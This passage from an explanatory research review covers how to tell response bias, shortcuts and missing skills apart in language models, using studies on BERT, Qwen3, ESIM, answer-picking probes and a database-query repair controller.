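The repair only partly confirms that the model had checked the logic. Most of the altered conclusions reversed a statement, which can make a sentence implausible whatever the premises are. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still ranked valid conclusions above altered ones 82% of the time. A model that judged only plausibility could therefore show much of the same improvement.

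A second task rules out this possibility. The model reads a list of moves on a grid and judges whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position is the right answer to another item, so the model can't tell from the position alone whether it is right. Moving the threshold on the model's scores raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%, so those scores must have reflected the moves, if only roughly.

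On longer paths, Qwen3-0.6B again answered "yes" to everything and again got 50%, but for a different reason. This time neither its scores (54%) nor a probe (58%) ranked right positions much above wrong ones, so a new threshold can't help much.

Villuri and colleagues also found a format problem in a larger model. Qwen3-8B scored 85% on the logic task when it could answer freely, compared with 93% for Qwen3-4B. But 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". When it had to choose between the two, it scored 94%.

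### Examples that contradict a surface rule

On HANS, which tests whether models rely on surface rules in inference, BERT often judged that *The lawyer saw the actor* implies *The actor saw the lawyer*. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) compared two explanations. BERT might lack the necessary information about syntax, or it might have the information but have seen too few training examples that required it. In the first case, BERT would need many examples of each construction, while in the second, a few examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others.

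One study trained BERT on about 297,000 ordinary examples plus as many as 1,215 with the subject and object swapped. With 405 of the swapped examples, BERT got every swapped HANS item right. Accuracy on relative clauses, which the swaps did not target, rose from 33% to 83%. Adding examples with shuffled words and random labels brought no improvement.

BERT still failed on passives, with 13% accuracy even after the largest addition. This suggests that it did not simply become more likely to answer "doesn't follow", since that would have helped with passives too. A rule that only compared the order of the nouns would fail on passives, but it wouldn't explain the gain on relative clauses. *The actors called the banker who the tourists saw* doesn't imply *The banker called the tourists*, although "banker" comes before "tourists" in both. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had usable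 information about some constructions but may have lacked it for passives.

### Written steps for an unfinished computation

Adding layers means training a new model, so it is easier to test whether the existing one ran out of computation by letting it write out its steps. In the comparison by Amouyal and colleagues, reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 25% to about 86% on doubly nested clauses, which fits an unfinished computation. But its accuracy fell 12 points on ordinary object relatives, which have less nesting, so writing out the steps did more than let the model finish its computation.

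The written steps don't always follow the grammar, either. In some of the traces Madhusudan and colleagues examined, the models chose a plausible relationship over the stated one or refused to report an implausible one. A useful control is to have the model write an equally long text about something else before it answers. If that helps as much, the content of the steps wasn't responsible for the improvement.

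### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

Fine-tuning can bring out a skill the model already has or teach it a new one. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed training a failing model on a few of the hard examples, then testing it on both hard and ordinary ones. With 100 examples, an older inference model called ESIM regained over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on items with misleading word overlap and stayed accurate on ordinary items. The training hardly helped on misspelled sentences.

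The same method closed the whole gap on a test of numerical reasoning, again with 100 examples, but ESIM got worse on ordinary items. ESIM probably hadn't learned any arithmetic, because three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on that test. For example, 35% of the items had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same answer.

Three controls help to separate releasing a skill from teaching one. The first is to use very little data and measure how much the model learns from it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure for this. The loss on an example is the surprisal of its correct answer, in bits. For n training examples:

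excess description length = (sum of the losses on each example before the model trains on it) − n × (final average loss on new examples)

Suppose a model's loss starts at 1 bit per answer, the same as guessing by coin flip, and ends at 0.1 bits. If it reaches 0.1 after 10 of 100 examples, the total loss is 10 × 1 + 90 × 0.1 = 19 bits. Subtracting the final loss for all 100 examples, 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits, leaves 9 bits. If the model improves slowly over 1,000 examples, averaging 0.6 bits each, the result is 600 − 100 = 500 bits. With random labels, the expected result is zero because nothing in them helps with new examples.

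*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out a skill a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one, and that controlled experiments tied this difference to what the model already knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

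However, a model also needs very little information to learn a simple shortcut or correct a bias. Changing one number, the threshold, raised Qwen3-0.6B from 50% to 81%. A tester should therefore correct the threshold before fine-tuning and count only the further improvement from fine-tuning.

The second control is to train another copy of the model on unrelated data. For a repair aimed at object relatives, this can be the same number of simple sentences, with the same kind of question and the same answer options. If that copy improves as much on object relatives as the repaired one, the training fixed the model's handling of the format or its bias.

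The third is transfer to constructions absent from the training, as in Wilson and Frank's test of a made-up verb in the passive. After training on *the dog that the cat chased*, a model should also handle *It was the dog that the cat chased* and *the dog that the cat near the horse chased*, with new animals and verbs. Success on both would make it less likely that the model was using a shortcut. Failure would be harder to interpret, because training might have brought out knowledge the model already had of one construction, while the model had never learned the other.

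### Letting a probe choose the answer

If a model represents the right answer but doesn't use it, a probe could choose the answer instead. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe trained to detect errors to pick the one most likely to be right. The table shows accuracy for Mistral-7B:

| Test | Usual answer | Random pick from the 30 | Most frequent of the 30 | Probe's choice |
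|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| Math | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% |
| Winobias (whom a pronoun refers to) | 69% | 58% | 62% | 83% |

In the best-known result, the model's usual answer was right on 19% of the Winobias questions where one wrong answer dominated the 30 samples, while the probe's choice was right on 70%. Part of this difference comes from the selection, because the usual answer is bound to score low on questions chosen for a dominant wrong answer. A fairer baseline is a random pick, which was right 30% of the time. On questions the model mostly got right, the probe lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%.

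Orgad and colleagues presented the method as a diagnostic tool, not as a fix. They trained their probes on labelled answers to the same kind of question, and on other tasks the probes rarely detected errors better than the model's own output scores did.

*Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers more accurately than any score based on the model's outputs. On 56% of the paper's questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, and on some questions the model almost never produced an answer that the internal score ranked perfectly, so choosing among samples can't repair those cases.

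Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions and trained probes to tell which were correct. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes, because the wrong answers were often fragments. The researchers argue that a probe is evidence of hidden knowledge only if it outperforms both the visible text and the model's own scores. On the yes/no logic task, the probe ranked 96% of pairs correctly for Qwen3-0.6B, against 89% for the model's scores. For Qwen3-8B, the two performed almost equally well.

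Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, edited a model's hidden states. They trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose, then shifted each state until the second probe's scores matched the first's. The edits improved accuracy. But if the first probe had learned the task from its training labels, the edit would pass on that probe's answers, so the improvement doesn't show that the model already had them.

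Some of the gap that Park and colleagues measured may also come from response bias. On one test of social bias, the probe beat Llama 3.1 8B by 29 points. About half of such questions call for the answer "undetermined", which the model rarely chose. Adjusting the threshold for choosing that answer might have closed part of the gap without a probe.

### Requests missing from a database query

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) sorted a model's natural errors by diagnosis and then tried the same repair on each kind. Their models read a conversation with a customer and wrote a database query, such as a search for a cheap hotel in the north. A query contains fields, such as price, and values, such as "cheap". When a query left out something the customer had asked for, Dokme and Heck used a linear readout to estimate whether the model represented that the field was needed. They also gave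 the model the field's name and checked which value it preferred.

To repair the error, they added the missing field's name to the query and let the model fill in the value:

| Profile | Measurements | Cases (Qwen-7B) | Repaired (Qwen-7B) | Repaired (Llama-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The readout doesn't detect the field | 230 | 48% | 13% |
| Binding | The readout detects the field, but the model prefers a wrong value | 38 | 13% | 4% |
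| Deployment | The readout detects the field and the model doesn't prefer a wrong value | 197 | 93% | 49% |
| Ambiguous | No clear result | 222 | 55% | 13% |

The profiles predict which errors the repair will fix, partly because the second measurement and the repair both supply the field's name and use the value that follows. This overlap made binding errors almost certain to be repaired less often than deployment errors. The structure cases were not checked for the preferred value, so they probably include some binding errors, which would lower their repair rate. Dokme and Heck accept that the profiles don't identify separate mechanisms.

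They also built a controller that edits the model's query before it reaches the database. If the readout gives a missing field a probability above 70%, the controller adds the field and copies its value from the customer's words. It can delete a field whose probability is below 50%, unless something the customer said supports it. In simulated conversations with five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 32% to 62%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 27% to 37%. Even with queries built from the correct requirements, the models completed only 42% of the tasks.

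In one control, removing fields that the database doesn't accept raised the share of correct queries to 44.5%, so about two fifths of the improvement could come from fixing the format. In replays of recorded conversations, the controller got 71% of Qwen-7B's queries right. Versions with a shuffled readout, random edits or text rules alone reached at most 59%, so the readout's information about each conversation mattered.

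The controller restored 83% of the deployment omissions and 13% of the binding omissions, as we would expect from a readout that detects fields but not values. A similar controller for relative clauses could identify the chaser from the model's hidden states and overwrite the model's answer. That would raise the score even if the model could never use the information.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

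If testers mistake a response bias for a missing ability, a benchmark will understate what a model can do and may rank models by how well the wording suits them. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order. Accuracy fell steadily as the average score gap moved away from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Testers would make the opposite mistake if they took a learned shortcut for a skill the model already had, and so credited ESIM with numerical reasoning.

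A wrong diagnosis also leads to wrong predictions about larger models. On the logic task, when the models had to choose "yes" or "no", accuracy jumped from 50% for Qwen3-0.6B to 92% for Qwen3-4B, which looks like a new ability suddenly appearing. With the threshold corrected, accuracy rose from 81% to 93%.

A correct diagnosis of one small model may not apply to another. Amouyal and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B, 8B and 14B without reasoning. Scores rose with size on object relatives (52%, 77% and 91%) but fell on garden paths like *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods* (36%, 28% and 12%), so switching to a larger model would have helped only with the object relatives.

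Randomness in training adds to the uncertainty. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models of the same size, trained from different random starts, often either solve a task reliably or fail it completely. Larger models succeed more often. The paper's own experiments, which cover ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, link the sudden successes to when a model learns the attention patterns the task needs. To predict what a larger model will do, researchers therefore need to know how many training runs succeed at each size.
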